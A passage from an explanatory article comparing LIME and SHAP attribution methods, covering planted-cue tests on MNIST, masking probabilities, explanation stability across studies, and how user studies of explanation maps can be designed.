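A stronger test trains a network to rely on a known cue and checks whether the map highlights that cue. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a version of MNIST in which the brightness of the top-left corner indicates the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. The network was more than 99 percent accurate, and removing the corner showed that the network relied heavily on it. Attributions that used training images as fill-ins highlighted the corner. The output of an edge detector, which ignores the network, traced the digit and looked more convincing.

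A planted cue also needs a suitable fill-in. In this example, the corner is already black in images of the digit 0, so any method with a black fill-in would give the corner zero attribution, although the network uses it.

Planted cues can also expose weaknesses in other tests. One popular test compares the maps of a trained network with those of a randomly initialised one, assuming they should differ. Sturmfels and colleagues scattered dots across MNIST images and set the dots' brightness according to the digit. The maps of an accurate network and a random one then looked the same, even though the attribution method was working properly.

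For simple detectors, we can calculate the attributions LIME and SHAP would give with unlimited masks. The table lists them for each relevant region. In these calculations, LIME keeps each region independently with the stated probability, and its fit has no penalty.

| What the detector needs | Shapley value | LIME, keeping 50 percent | LIME, keeping 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular region | 1 | 1 | 1 |
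| All of ten regions | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.39 |
| Any one of ten regions | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.000000001 |

LIME matches SHAP exactly if the cue fits inside one region, as a small watermark might. If the detector needs ten regions at once, LIME will probably fail in practice when it hides half of the image, because only about one in 1,000 masks keeps all ten. KernelSHAP finds them with 50 superpixels and 1,024 masks because its sample includes every mask that removes a single region. LIME also finds them when it keeps 90 percent of the image, and its masked images then look much more like the original.

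The last row describes the husky classifier with an inpainter that restores all the snow as long as some of it is visible. Removing a few snowy regions therefore has no effect, and both versions of LIME miss the cue. SHAP finds it because it also uses masks that keep only one or two regions. Averaging over coalitions of every size helps here, but it relies on heavily masked images, where a network is least likely to behave normally. If ResNet-50 predicts "crossword puzzle" whenever most of a photograph is missing, KernelSHAP may also miss the snow.

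### Stability when LIME and SHAP run side by side

Different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. Disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, so researchers often measure whether each method at least gives consistent explanations.

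The most detailed recent comparison of this kind, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026), uses tabular census data. Patel trained a random forest and explained its predictions for the same 120 people several times each with LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME's explanations were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP's. Patel also replaced each person's exact age with one of three, five or ten representative values, without retraining the model. This changed SHAP's explanations more than LIME's in every condition, with effect sizes of 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 is the maximum.

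The second result is not necessarily a fault in SHAP. Patel proves that for KernelSHAP, rounding the ages is equivalent to explaining the unchanged model for a slightly different person against different background records. An explanation should change if the model's output does. LIME has no such equivalence, so the two methods were not explaining quite the same thing.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also found SHAP generally more stable than LIME on random forests and support vector machines. But SHAP may still not be stable enough to rely on. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), SHAP and LIME both averaged below the paper's robustness threshold of 0.5 on neural networks trained on tabular data, while DeepLIFT scored much higher.

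These results may not carry over to photographs. A table with 12 columns has only 4,096 coalitions, so KernelSHAP can evaluate a large share of them with little sampling error, but it can evaluate only a tiny fraction of the coalitions for an image with 50 superpixels. LIME's image software also works differently from its version for tables, and with default settings it ranked the strongest superpixels quite consistently in tests by Lindl and colleagues.

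*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) concludes that for images, segmentation and smoothing matter more than which perturbation-based method the user picks, so the choice between the two methods may not be the most important one. This conclusion fits the experiment on scanned documents, where text boxes did much better than superpixels.

### What user studies can measure

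Asking people which map they prefer, as in the ratings of GLIME and ShapBPT, mainly shows which map matches their expectations. Someone shown the edge detector's output next to a correct map of the network that uses the corner will probably choose the edges.

Asking people to find a fault, as Ribeiro and colleagues did in the husky study, is more informative. The same design could compare LIME with SHAP by showing each method's maps to a different group. Both methods would need the same superpixels, fill-in and number of model evaluations, so that they differed only in how they choose and weight masks. Some of the networks should have no planted fault, because otherwise a map that makes people suspicious of every classifier would appear to work.
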